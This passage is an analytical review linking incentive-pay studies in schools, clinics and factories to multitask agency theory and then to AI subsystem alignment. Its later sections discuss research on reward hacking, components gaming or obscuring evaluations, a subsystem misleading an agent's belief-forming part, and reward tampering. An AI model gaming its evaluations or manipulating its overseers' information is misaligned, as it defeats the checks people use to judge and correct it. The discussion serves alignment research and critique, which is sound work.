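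Results were better in India, where Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. In 100 of them, chosen at random, each teacher could earn a bonus for her own pupils' progress in maths and language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's progress, and the remaining 100 had no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

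After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned nothing extra. Muralidharan and Sundararaman report gains on questions that tested understanding as well as on mechanical ones. The teachers came to school no more often than before, but they taught more, and more effectively, when they were there. In *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) followed the schools for five years. Children who spent all of primary school under the scheme finished 0.54 standard deviations ahead in maths and 0.35 in language.

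Glewwe and colleagues suggested a less favourable explanation for the gains in science and social studies. Some questions were multiple choice, so pupils may have applied exam technique they had learned for the rewarded subjects. That could account for part of the gains, but it doesn't suggest any loss in science or social studies.

### Why the findings differ

Most of these findings are compatible with the model once we consider how the tasks interact. In the Chinese factories, quantity competed with quality because a worker who packs a clock faster has less time to notice a missing part. In Andhra Pradesh, one teacher usually teaches a class every subject, and a child who reads better can learn more from the same science lesson.

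British doctors did more of some kinds of unpaid work and less of others. Ho and colleagues cite evidence of "halo effects", in which paying doctors for an activity with one group of patients led them to do more of it with other patients. The paid and unpaid tasks were complements in this case, since a doctor who has got into the habit of asking about smoking will probably ask everyone. But blood tests that no target covered were substitutes for the paid work. They require separate thought in a ten-minute appointment, and they fell behind.

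The amount of unmeasured work people do without a bonus also matters, because a bonus can't reduce it by more than that amount. In the numerical example with k = 0.5, an agent on a fixed wage does 0.67 units of the unmeasured task. If she enjoyed the work only a fifth as much, she would do 0.13 units, so a bonus could take away at most 0.13. Muralidharan and Sundararaman use this reasoning to explain why their bonuses did no harm. An earlier survey had found a quarter of Indian teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half doing any teaching. They also suspect that good teaching and exam preparation differ less in India than elsewhere, which would make a shift between them less harmful.

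Kenyan teachers were absent nearly as often as Indian ones, so low effort without bonuses may explain why neither experiment found harm, but not why Indian pupils gained more widely. The rewards were similar in size, but the Kenyan prizes went to whole schools. In India, individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for school-wide bonuses. Another difference is that the Kenyan formula let teachers gain a lot just by getting pupils to turn up for the exam. Glewwe and colleagues thought it difficult to tell which differences mattered.

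In the model, an agent's willingness to work without a bonus is fixed, which may be the model's weakest assumption here. Ho and colleagues found data covering both the start and the end of payment for 14 kinds of care. Quality was 1.4 points above trend three years after payment began, and 3.9 points below trend three years after it stopped. One explanation they consider is that payment had weakened doctors' own motivation. A more mundane explanation is that doctors still provided some of the care but stopped recording it.

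Unpaid effort can also rise. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Slonim in which people doing data entry made fewer mistakes but produced no more output when they were paid a generous flat wage. In the model, a higher salary has no effect on effort.

Several studies seem to have found no harm because people expected someone to check their work. Hossain and List had earlier run a bonus experiment in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks whose quality the managers could see, and found no loss of quality. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its referees to submit reports on time, they worked faster and gave equally good recommendations to the editor, who knew their names. But their comments to the papers' authors, who didn't know who had written them, became slightly shorter. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025) describes American nursing homes that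 responded strongly to a central inspection and abandoned nearly all the changes as soon as it ended. If people expect someone to check a task, they already have a reason to do it well, and a bonus for other work has to compete with that reason.

A bonus can change how closely workers expect to be monitored. Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues (2012) found that workers on piece rates produced better work than workers on a flat wage. The multitask model predicts the opposite if quality competes with quantity. They argue that workers don't know how closely an employer can monitor them, and conclude from a piece rate that she must be good at it. This explanation is more plausible for temporary staff than for people who have worked in the same factory for years and know that nobody traces the defects.

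In a laboratory experiment by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (2004), each agent had two tasks, and an enforceable contract could reward only one of them. Principals chose between a piece rate for that task and an unenforceable promise of a bonus, which they could pay after seeing the agent's work on both. Almost all agents on piece rates concentrated on the rewarded task and ignored the other. Agents who were promised a bonus worked hard on both, and many principals paid them substantial bonuses, although a purely selfish principal would have paid nothing. As participants learned which contract worked better, most principals came to offer the bonus. This is some of the strongest support for crowding out and for the subjective bonuses that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy studied. But a laboratory task takes little time and has no lasting consequences, and an employer's staff may trust her less than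 the participants trusted each other.

The length of a study can also change its findings. A one-year study of the British scheme would have found no harm to unpaid care. In Kenya, teachers took the prizes more seriously once they had seen a prize-giving, and the gap between the two exams appeared only in the second year. The charity's exam also switched from multiple-choice to mostly written answers that year, which may have contributed. Each bonus in the Chinese factories lasted about a day, so the experiment couldn't show whether managers would eventually have noticed the extra defects and tightened inspection. But longer studies don't always find more harm, as the five-year results from India show.

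People devised most of these explanations after seeing the results, which weakens them. None of the studies measured C₁₂, the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. Anyone free to choose among interaction between tasks, unpaid effort, monitoring and time could explain almost any pattern in half a dozen studies. The comparison between hourly and piece-rate workers in China is closer to a real test, but the two groups worked in different factories and did different jobs, so pay may not be the only reason they responded differently.

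### Outcomes that researchers can measure

In every field study of crowding out, the researcher can report a fall only in work that she has managed to measure, so work that nobody can measure, such as encouraging curiosity, never appears in the results. The employer could also measure whatever the researcher measured and pay accordingly. For example, if an inspector can count defects, the factory could count them too and base pay on the count.

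The studies can still test the model even though researchers were able to measure the neglected work. Holmström and Milgrom's argument requires only that the agent's reward doesn't depend on a task, whether measuring that task is impossible, too expensive or merely something the principal hasn't tried. The Chinese workers had no more reason to take care than if nobody could ever have seen a defect. But if researchers can observe the neglected work at reasonable cost, the principal should probably start to measure it before she weakens the reward. Hong and colleagues recommend the even cheaper option of observing the unrewarded work, and perhaps publishing the results, without basing pay on them.

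It is harder to know whether the results apply to work that really cannot be measured. They may understate the harm, because the outcomes researchers can easily test tend to resemble the ones employers reward. The unrewarded school subjects in India also had written tests, so a teacher who got better at preparing pupils for one test would almost inevitably help them with the others. Curiosity may be less closely related to maths scores than science scores are. But researchers testing the theory look for jobs where they expect a trade-off, as Hong and colleagues did when they chose lightly inspected tasks, and this would overstate how common the harm is.

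Researchers can learn a little about unmeasured work by recording how people spend their time instead of what they achieve. The Quebec survey recorded how doctors divided their week among patients, teaching, administration and research. If a bonus increases the hours spent on measured tasks while total hours stay the same, people must be spending less time on other tasks, even if nobody can measure what that work was worth. In Kenya, observers sat in on lessons as well as examining test results, and found no change in how teachers taught.

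Time records would still not show whether a doctor spends more of the same ten-minute visit looking at the screen. Asking people may be the only way to find out. After the British scheme began, patients reported slightly worse continuity of care. Ho and colleagues also cite several interview studies in which practice staff thought the targets left less attention for patients' own concerns. Such reports are weak evidence about causes, since staff who dislike targets have a reason to blame them, but they describe a part of the job that none of the 42 indicators in Doran's study covered.

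## The case that components would neglect an agent's unmeasured goals

An agent with a problem too large to solve in one step has to break it into smaller ones, and the parts that work on these may end up with goals of their own. Demski and Garrabrant use *subsystem alignment* to mean keeping such parts from working against each other or toward goals that nobody intended. They treat it as a puzzle about agents in general, though they cite the risks of advanced AI as one of the main reasons for recent interest in it.

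Demski and Garrabrant's simplest example is an agent with two parts. The epistemic part aims only at accurate beliefs. The instrumental part acts on the world and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable than the epistemic part, it may find it easier to mislead the epistemic part than to improve anything. A company has a similar problem if its sales department can alter the figures that the accountants use to judge the department. Demski and Garrabrant call this a "straw agent design" and admit that treating the two parts as separate agents isn't very realistic.

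Misleading the epistemic part is manipulation, as in Baker's models, rather than neglect, but the epistemic part can neglect things too. Suppose a medical agent is unsure whether a new treatment works, and its epistemic part is rewarded only for accurate beliefs about that, not for patients' health. This part would favour trying the treatment on more and more patients to reduce the uncertainty, even when the agent as a whole should stop early for the patients' sake. Demski and Garrabrant only touch on this possibility in a footnote, where they warn that an overly strong epistemic part could also cause trouble.

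### Why a component's goal is narrower than the agent's

A component that designs stairs should care about stairs only as part of a house. Otherwise, it might propose a magnificent staircase that leaves no room for a kitchen. Giving the component the full goal of building a good house could prevent this, but the agent would then contain a second house-builder and would have saved no work by dividing the problem. The component therefore gets a narrower goal, such as a high score for safe and comfortable stairs. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent could get a component to do a task, and not merely convince the agent that it has, without giving the component all of the agent's goals.

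They think this might not be very hard when someone designs the component deliberately. They worry more about components found by a search that tries many candidates and keeps those that score well. A search for a good pizza-maker might produce a component that likes kneading dough. Kneading dough helped to make pizza in every case the search tried, so this preference would not have lowered the component's score, but the component could later knead dough even when that doesn't help to make pizza.

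Demski and Garrabrant use Goodhart's law to explain why a narrow goal does harm, and they distinguish four forms of it. A team that picks players by height will find that the tallest are, on average, less good than their height suggested. A relationship that holds in the normal range may break down at extreme values. A measure may be correlated with the goal without causing it, as umbrellas are with rain. And someone may manipulate the measure on purpose. The multitask model offers a more specific reason. A component has limited time and computing power, so whatever it spends on its score it can't spend on anything else.

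### From the firm to the composite agent

Holmström and Milgrom's model carries over to a composite agent as follows:

| In a firm | In a composite agent |
|---|---|
| Principal | The whole, or whichever part of it sets the internal rewards |
| Agent | A component |
| Effort on each task | Computing power, attention or time that the component spends on each goal |
| Value of the work, B | How well the whole achieves its goals |
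| Performance measure | An internal score, such as the error in a prediction |
| Incentive strength, α | How far the score shapes the component's behaviour, compared with anything else that shapes it |
| Unpaid effort | Work on unscored goals that the component does anyway |
| Cost of effort, C | What the whole could have done with the same resources |
| Salary and risk premium | None |

There are precedents for much of this. In the model in Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the principal is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It may decline to develop new capabilities for gaining power, because it would have the same trouble controlling them that people have controlling it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the multitask model to a human designer and an AI system. A robot asked to fetch coffee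 has at least two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way, though its designer thinks of them as one. The paper suggests that a designer who can't reliably reward a self-driving car for considerate driving may have to reward its speed less than she otherwise would.

As the last row of the table shows, a component doesn't need persuading to take the job, and the whole doesn't have to compensate it for risk. This removes the trade-off against risk in the 1991 formula, but not the fixed-wage result, which holds even for an agent who is indifferent to risk. Useless work still consumes resources, but directly rather than by raising the salary bill.

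Weak incentives are harder to apply to an agent's components. In the 1991 model they work because teachers and contractors do some unmeasured work without being paid for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain part of the reason with the example of a person hired to move boxes, whose contract doesn't mention a vase in her path. She walks around it because breaking it could harm her reputation or lose her the job, and she would probably feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase, and a component that responds only to its own score has no such reasons either. If the agent sets the reward for that score to zero, the component has no reason to do anything.

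If one score is the only thing that guides a component, multiplying the score by a tenth doesn't weaken the incentive, because the same action still scores highest. The whole has to weaken something else, such as how hard the component optimizes. Demski and Garrabrant describe one such proposal, *quantilization*. Instead of choosing the option with the highest score, the component picks at random from the top fraction f of a set of options that the whole trusts on average. If the average error in the score across the whole set is at most c, the component's choice will be overrated by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.001, that limit is 0.1 when it picks from the top 1% and 0.01 when it picks from the top 10%. They point out that it's unclear where the trusted set would come from, and that such a component has no particular reason to keep optimizing only this weakly if it improves itself.

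*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a related result for a designer and an AI system. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, but the same system would produce something valuable if its capabilities were limited by the right amount. Limiting capability serves the same purpose here as a low α does in a firm.

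### Optimizing an incomplete list of goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces wages with an objective that a robot pursues directly. A person values L attributes of the world but gives the robot an objective that includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

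Their Theorem 1 is that if the robot's optimization settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so it would not have settled there.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but only the first two are in its objective. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. Suppose the system starts with 3 of each rewarded attribute and 6.4 of each of the others, for a total value of 18.8, and that no attribute can fall below zero. As the system shifts attention to the rewarded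 attributes, total value first rises to 20, when it has 5 of everything. The system continues until it has 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others. Total value has then dropped to 14.1, so the designers would gain from running the system only if they stopped it partway.

Under Theorem 2, optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually push value below any given level, however low, if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that the world can't change without limit in any direction and remain both possible and acceptable. This condition holds, for example, when increasing any attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses.

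The condition fails when attributes are perfect substitutes. If value is s₁ + s₂ and resources limit s₁ + s₂ to 10, a robot that maximizes only s₁ can convert any amount of s₂ into s₁, and value stays at 10. The argument for weak incentives in the 1991 model has the same limitation.

In another respect, this result is harsher than Holmström and Milgrom's. Their agent stops doing unmeasured work, while this robot also uses up whatever was there before. Whether a component could do the same depends on what it can change. A staircase designer that can take floor space from other rooms could do so. If its space is fixed and it can't affect the rest of the building, it can only do damage within that space. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy similarly prevents the robot from altering the unmentioned attributes, so that every gain in a suitably chosen objective is a gain in value. They admit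 that this is hard to arrange when those attributes are many and unknown.

Their other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each stage the person rewards the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and she revises the list as the ranking changes. If the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast, each step is an improvement. A composite agent might be good at this, since it could revise its internal rewards far more often than an employer can renegotiate pay. But the person in this model can see every attribute and knows how much each one matters, and she only lacks room for all of them in one objective. Revising the list can't help with a goal that the composite agent can't observe.

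### A component that partly shares the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot follows only its objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build explicitly on the 1991 model and allow for an AI system that has partly adopted its designer's goal, which brings back something like unpaid effort.

In their model the quality of the system's work has N dimensions, worth w₁ to w_N per unit to the designer. The evaluation rewards only the first K of these, at rates r₁ to r_K. The system divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, with diminishing returns on each. It behaves as if it were maximizing total quality with these *effective weights*:

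- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on a rewarded dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ on an unrewarded dimension

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far behaviour follows the reward rather than the designer's goal. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation.

Under Proposition 1, the system puts too little effort into every unrewarded dimension, and the designer ends up with less than the first best. The proof uses the ratio of effective to true weight, which is 1 − λ for each unrewarded dimension and larger for each rewarded one. Multiplying every weight by the same number would not change the allocation of effort, so only differences in this ratio matter. Suppose that a dimension with the lowest ratio received more effort than in the first best. Then every other dimension would also have to receive more, because its weight has not fallen relative to that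 one. This is impossible because the budget is fixed.

The designer in the model need not be human, so let the whole agent be the designer and one of its components be the system. Suppose the agent has two goals of equal value (w₁ = w₂ = 1), rewards only the first (r₁ = 1), and gives the component one unit of effort to divide between them. Effort e on either goal produces √e, so output rises with effort at a rate of 1/(2√e). The component divides its effort so that this rate, multiplied by the goal's effective weight, is the same for both goals. Effort on each goal is therefore proportional to the square of its effective weight. At λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5 and their squares are 1 and 0.25, so the unmeasured goal gets 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the effort.

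| λ | Effort on the unmeasured goal | Share of first-best value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 77% |
| 1 | 0% | 71% |

Effort on the unmeasured goal falls much faster than total value. At λ = 0.5 the component has cut that effort by more than half, but the whole loses only 5% of the value, because the component redirects the effort to something the whole also wants. (The share of value here is the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights. In Baker's model it was the cosine squared, since the principal also had to cover the cost of extra effort.) The loss would be much greater if the second goal were essential. For example, if value were the product of the two outputs, a component that divided its effort as in the row for λ = 0.9 would achieve only 20% of the first best.

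A weaker reward reduces the neglect. If λ stays at 0.9 but r₁ falls from 1 to 0.1, the effective weights become 0.19 and 0.1, and effort on the unmeasured goal rises from 1% to 22%. With no reward, the component divides its effort equally. So a fixed wage is also best in this model, though for a rather unconvincing reason. The component always uses its entire budget and follows the whole's goal unless something else diverts it, so rewards serve no purpose. The model can show that a reward causes neglect, but not how strong a reward should be.

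### Where the theorem goes wrong

Wang and Huang state their axioms more broadly than their proof allows. Their axiom about evaluation requires only that the evaluation have fewer dimensions than quality (K < N), and they say they place no restriction on how it maps quality's dimensions to its own. But their effective weights depend on a much narrower assumption, that the evaluation measures some dimensions of quality separately and omits the others entirely.

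Suppose the whole in the example rewards the component on one number, the total value q₁ + q₂. The evaluation has one dimension and quality has two, so the axiom holds. An extra unit of either kind of quality raises the reward by 1, so both effective weights equal 1. The component divides its effort equally at every λ, including λ = 1, and reaches the first best. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't follow from the axioms as stated.

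Wang and Huang anticipate part of this objection. They consider a proposal to judge a system's work as a whole with a single overall score. They reply that one number carries very little information about many dimensions, and that a system with only one number to go on can improve in only one direction, leaving every other direction uncontrolled. One number does carry little information, but that doesn't show that the system will neglect anything. A shopkeeper who sees only her total profit can't tell which product earned it, yet the owner wants any change that raises the total. If the score rises in the same direction as value, there is no need to control the other directions.

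Having as many scores as goals doesn't guarantee good results either. Suppose the whole rewards both goals, the first at 1 and the second at 0.1, with λ = 0.9. Evaluation now covers both goals, so Wang and Huang would treat the case as outside their framework. But the effective weights are 1 and 0.19, and the second goal gets only 3.5% of the effort. The result depends on whether the rewards for different kinds of work are in proportion to their value, as in Feltham and Xie's account of congruity, which is a separate question from how many dimensions the evaluation has.

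Wang and Huang make a related mistake in one of the paper's corollaries, where they claim that a system puts too little effort into a rewarded dimension whenever the reward rate is below the true value (rᵢ < wᵢ). If r₁ is 0.9 in the two-goal example, with λ = 0.5, the measured goal still gets 78% of the effort, well above its first-best share of half. Their Proposition 1 implies this excess, because with two goals and a fixed budget, any effort taken from the unmeasured goal goes to the measured one.

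A narrower version of the theorem still holds. If a reward depends on some goals and not at all on others, and the component can move effort freely between them, the component will neglect the unrewarded goals. Real overall scores may well leave out some goals entirely. For instance, someone who judges a report by reading it may be unable to tell whether the author checked the sources. But anyone applying the theorem has to show that the score leaves out a goal, and can't infer this from the score being a single number. Wang and Huang also note that work on a rewarded goal sometimes helps an unrewarded one, which reduces the neglect.

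An agent may find gaps in its internal scores more easily than an employer finds gaps in a bonus scheme. Wang and Huang point out that an AI system's reward is often a known mathematical function, so a designer can calculate how much the reward responds to each kind of quality before using it. The designer must still identify every kind of quality and work out how much each is worth.

### When a small error is enough

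In the example with √e, a slightly wrong reward causes only a slight loss, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a case where a slight error produces the worst possible outcome. This case is directly relevant to components, because a component is usually rewarded for a means to the agent's goals.

Their model has three states. In the first, the agent has to wait, and nothing of value happens. The second is a means, which has a value of −1 per step. The third is the end, which has a large value M, and after it the agent goes back to waiting. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and M is 20. The best plan is to pass through the means as quickly as possible, which yields 19 every 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step.

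Now suppose the reward is correct except that it adds 1 for each step spent at the means instead of subtracting 1. Going on to the end earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the means earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there and never reaches the end. The true result is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any reward above about 0.2 per step at the means, only 1% of what the end is worth, would have the same effect.

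A component that reads papers for a research agent could fail in this way. Reading is a means to discovery, but discoveries are rare and there is always more to read. According to Marklund and colleagues, designers often reward means deliberately because systems learn faster from frequent rewards than from rare ones. An agent would have the same reason to reward its components for means.

This result depends on a component being able to keep working on the means, such as reading, indefinitely. If the agent limits how long a component may read, the problem mostly goes away. Small errors in a reward are dangerous when a component can easily shift all its effort to the rewarded work, and much less dangerous when each further unit of that work brings less than the last. The home contractor in the 1991 model was just as sensitive to a small bonus as such a component is to a small error in its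 reward.

### Agents with many components

One score for total value distorts nothing, so the whole might reward every component for how well the whole is doing. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls a set of rewards *factored* if a component can never raise its own reward by lowering the value of the whole. Giving every component the whole's score meets this condition.

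Sharing a single score among components makes it hard to isolate the effect of each component's actions. If 100 components affect the score equally and independently, each accounts for only 1% of its variation, and the other 99% is noise for that component. Sharing the score can also require a lot of communication. In a large data network, every router would need to receive the throughput of the entire network at every step.

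A *difference reward* removes much of the noise. It is the value of the whole minus the value the whole would have had if the component had contributed nothing. The component's actions don't affect the subtracted part, so an action raises the reward by exactly as much as it raises the value of the whole. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that the subtraction also cancels some of the effects of other components. But it usually can't cancel them all. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that rewards can't in general be both factored and perfectly easy to learn from for every component.

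So even an agent that can measure its own success has a reason to give its components narrow scores. Narrow scores are distorted, but components can learn from them faster because they are less noisy than the agent's undistorted overall score. Baker's comparison of distortion and noise applies here, with slow learning in place of the risk premium. Faster learning may justify some neglect of the agent's unmeasured goals.

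Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding a social network's photo-tagging system for accurate tags and also for the network's size, advertising revenue or a lack of bad publicity. They mention the Google software that tagged Black people as gorillas. Such an error might hardly change an average accuracy score, but it would show up in broader measures of how the company is doing. None of these methods helps with a goal that is missing from the whole's score, because it will also be missing from every component's share of that score.

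Wang and Huang argue that neglect gets worse as a system gains more tools, because quality also depends on how well the tools work together. The same would apply to components, since stairs, for example, have to meet the landing. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of quality that it covers falls toward zero.

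They conclude that the distortion must grow as well, but this doesn't follow. Suppose all goals are equally valuable, the reward for each measured goal is 1, and output is √e as before. At λ = 0.9, the component achieves 77% of the first best when half the goals go unrewarded and 58% when nine-tenths do, but 77% again when 99% do and 96% when 99.9% do. In these last two cases, the few rewarded goals can't divert much effort, and the component spreads the rest as the whole would want. Only a component that follows its reward completely (λ = 1) keeps doing worse as the unrewarded share grows, falling to 3% when 99.9% of goals go unrewarded. The argument also counts the pairs as if each needed its own test, although trying to walk up the finished stairs tests many of them at once.

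As components become more capable, neglect may turn into interference. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a system will start spending effort on making its work harder to evaluate, because more production brings diminishing returns while the gains from gaming the evaluation keep growing. They have only a partial proof. Demski and Garrabrant feared much the same change in the instrumental part, and they advise that an agent shouldn't rely on its components being equally powerful or on being able to outwit them.

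Having several components can also be an advantage. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, model a designer who gives different rewards to several copies of one AI model and combines their outputs. She may want a list of references with a particular balance of narrow topics, for example, but each reward can depend only on broad features of the output, such as the list's general subject. A single copy tends to concentrate on a few kinds of output, and there are some mixtures that no reward can make it produce. She can sometimes get those mixtures by rewarding each copy for something different and combining the results.

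Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining outputs can help only if it does at least one of three things: produce something no single copy can make, include more kinds of output than any one copy supplied, or overcome a limit that each copy had reached. The second is like giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. Each component can neglect most of what the whole agent wants, as long as another component has a reason to supply it. But combining outputs, like adding performance measures, can't reward a quality that affects none of the features.

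## The case that components need not neglect them

The argument that components will neglect unmeasured goals treats a component like an employee who responds to a score and has limited effort to divide. Much of this reasoning comes from models of people and firms, and it may not apply to an agent's components.

### Components with no interests of their own

A principal needs incentives because her agent doesn't want exactly what she wants. Holmström and Milgrom briefly considered the case where he does. Their model doesn't require the principal to observe B, the value of the work, so B and the agent's private cost C play symmetrical roles in it. If B = −C, they have the same objective, and an incentive strength of zero achieves the first best.

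With α = 0, the agent chooses the efforts that maximize −C. Since −C equals B, these efforts also maximize B and the joint gain B − C, which equals 2B. Fixed pay carries no risk, so risk does not reduce this gain.

In this case a reward can only do harm. Take the cost function from the earlier example with k = 0.5, where the agent enjoys the first part of each task, and suppose the work is worth −C to the principal. On a fixed wage, the agent puts 0.67 into each task and the joint gain is 1.33. A reward of 0.5 for the first task lowers the joint gain to 1.00. A reward of 1 lowers it to zero, even without a risk premium, because the agent abandons the second task and overdoes the first.

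The condition B = −C is also stricter than necessary. It is enough for the agent to rank the available choices in the same order as the principal. For a component, −C stands for whatever it would pursue without a score. Only the choices it can make matter, so a staircase designer confined to a fixed space doesn't need to care about kitchens.

An agent may be able to set the preferences of its own parts, which an employer can't do with staff. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that an entity can choose its own sub-goals and configure its subsystems as it pleases, so setting their goals is trivial. Setting goals is much harder when a separate entity runs the subsystem, because the original entity can't change the other's goals at will. On this view, the multitask model suits an AI system that hires another AI system better than it suits a mind and its parts.

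However, a component with no interests is more like the home contractor on a fixed wage than like a component that satisfies B = −C. The contractor doesn't mind how he divides his time and does as the homeowner asks. This can also produce the first best, but only if the whole knows what to ask for. An agent that delegated the stairs because it couldn't work out how to design them doesn't know what to ask for, while a component that shared its goals could work it out alone.

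The best reply to this argument is that an agent can be free to set a goal without knowing which goal to set. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts that it is not trivial to choose sub-goals that serve the higher goal. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent may not fully understand its own goals. If it can't specify them exactly, it will struggle to guarantee that something it builds shares them. So B = −C is most plausible for a deliberately designed component that can't affect much outside its task, and least plausible for a component that a search happened to find.

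An agent might share its goals with a component without writing them out. Demski and Garrabrant describe an idea of Daniel Dewey's about an agent with a box that issues rewards. An agent that tries to get high readings from the box has a reason to tamper with it. If the agent instead uses the current box to evaluate the expected outcome of each plan, it will reject tampering, because that plan scores poorly. A component could likewise consult the whole agent's evaluation while choosing between plans, instead of receiving a score afterwards. The evaluation could then include goals that nobody can measure, provided the whole agent can roughly predict how each plan would affect them.

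An employer can rarely do this, which may be the best reason to expect less neglect inside an agent than inside a firm. But evaluating plans uses some of the resources the agent hoped to save by delegating. A component that searches many plans may also find some that the evaluation overrates.

### Components that are not agents

In the multitask model, the agent chooses how to divide effort, but many parts of a mind or a machine may not choose anything. Demski and Garrabrant consider a component that pursues stairs at the expense of the house. They acknowledge that the obvious way to avoid this is to search through possible staircases without creating anything that cares about stairs. They doubt this will always work, because they expect a powerful search to find solutions that are themselves agents.

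Some readers of Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an online version of the same discussion, were less worried. Rohin Shah commented that the post seemed to assume components with long-term goals. He suggested that a component could instead pursue a subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only normal strategies. When he writes a post, for example, he aims only to write a good one and rarely thinks about his wider goals. Yet he doesn't recheck every word, though someone with an unlimited desire for a good post might. He wasn't sure why, but thought his goal might include a time limit, or he might judge any unfamiliar strategy by his wider goals before adopting it.

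Limits of this kind can greatly reduce the damage. In the example by Marklund and colleagues, the agent stays at a means forever. Suppose it has to move on after five steps. It will use all five, but it then reaches the end and gets a true reward of 15 (20 for the end, less 1 for each step at the means) every 106 steps on average. That is about three-quarters of what the best plan yields, even though the limit doesn't correct the component's mistake about what matters.

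In another comment, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who built machine learning models at work, argued that engineers already deal with mismatches between a model's objective and their true goals. They can usually limit the trouble these cause without any advance in philosophy, because a model can affect the world only through its output, and engineers can restrict that output from outside. One of his models only chose which items to show a user. He thought not much could go wrong even if a superhuman intelligence took its place, as long as the output stayed the same.

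David Manheim replied that the discussion assumes the whole can't pass its full objective to the component. If the component doesn't know enough about the goal to achieve it, the problem is the same whether it is clever or stupid. He agreed that engineers have a good solution for one form of Goodhart's law, the disappointment that follows picking whatever scored highest, but only once someone has defined the goal well. Mistakes about cause and effect remain until somebody corrects the model.

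Manheim seems right that neglect doesn't require an agent. A program that orders the cheapest steel neglects rust without intending to. But nostalgebraist's argument is about how much harm results, and on that point it is somewhat persuasive. If a component's output can change the whole's value by at most 2%, its neglect can reduce that value by at most 2%, however capable the component is. Fifty such components could still eliminate all of the value together. A narrow output can also have large effects. The content recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example only chooses what to show people, but it eventually reduces the community's well-being to its minimum.

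In the same discussion, a commenter called bfinn suggested looking at business examples, such as how shareholders try to align managers. Manheim answered that principal–agent models assume the goal can be turned into a good metric. This isn't true of the 1991 model, which allows B to be unobservable. However, the principal in that model needs to know how much the unmeasured work is worth, because B₂ appears in the formula for α, so an agent that is unsure what it wants has a harder problem than the school in Holmström and Milgrom's example.

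A reader called Pattern asked in the comments how the part of an agent that forms beliefs could be too strong. Garrabrant replied that such a part might distort the agent's beliefs to gain control, then use that control to make the world more predictable. But he conceded that this scenario was "pretty unrealistic" and thought a component was much more likely to go off in some random direction. Neglect requires less than this scenario, since a component can neglect a goal without any plan to gain control.

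A commenter raised a broader version of the objection in response to Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, which calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. Kulveit's examples include companies, states and, in some respects, individual minds. His rough test is whether it is useful to explain both the parts and the whole in terms of beliefs and goals. The commenter argued that several agents are a very poor model of a single human mind, and that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The commenter expected the first artificial general intelligences to have separate parts, but did not expect it to be useful to describe those parts as agents.

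If a person is one agent who takes up different goals in turn, it is misleading to describe those goals as employees who bargain or scheme. But the agent in the 1991 model is also a single person with several tasks, and a person can still neglect the goals that bring no reward. The objection attributes the neglect to the whole mind instead of a component, but gives no reason to expect less of it.

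### Selection instead of incentives

An employee works for a bonus because she wants it, but a component may have no information about its score. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner explains that reinforcement learning trains an AI system by strengthening the computations that led to reward. For example, a reward for picking up trash strengthens the routines that recognize trash, look for it and put it away. Turner concludes that the trained system will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

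If he is right, the model's account of reward doesn't apply directly to trained components. A worker may slow down as soon as they learn that the bonus has ended, but a trained component would carry on as before until further training changed it. It also wouldn't necessarily look for new ways to raise its score, because it would have habits rather than a desire for reward.

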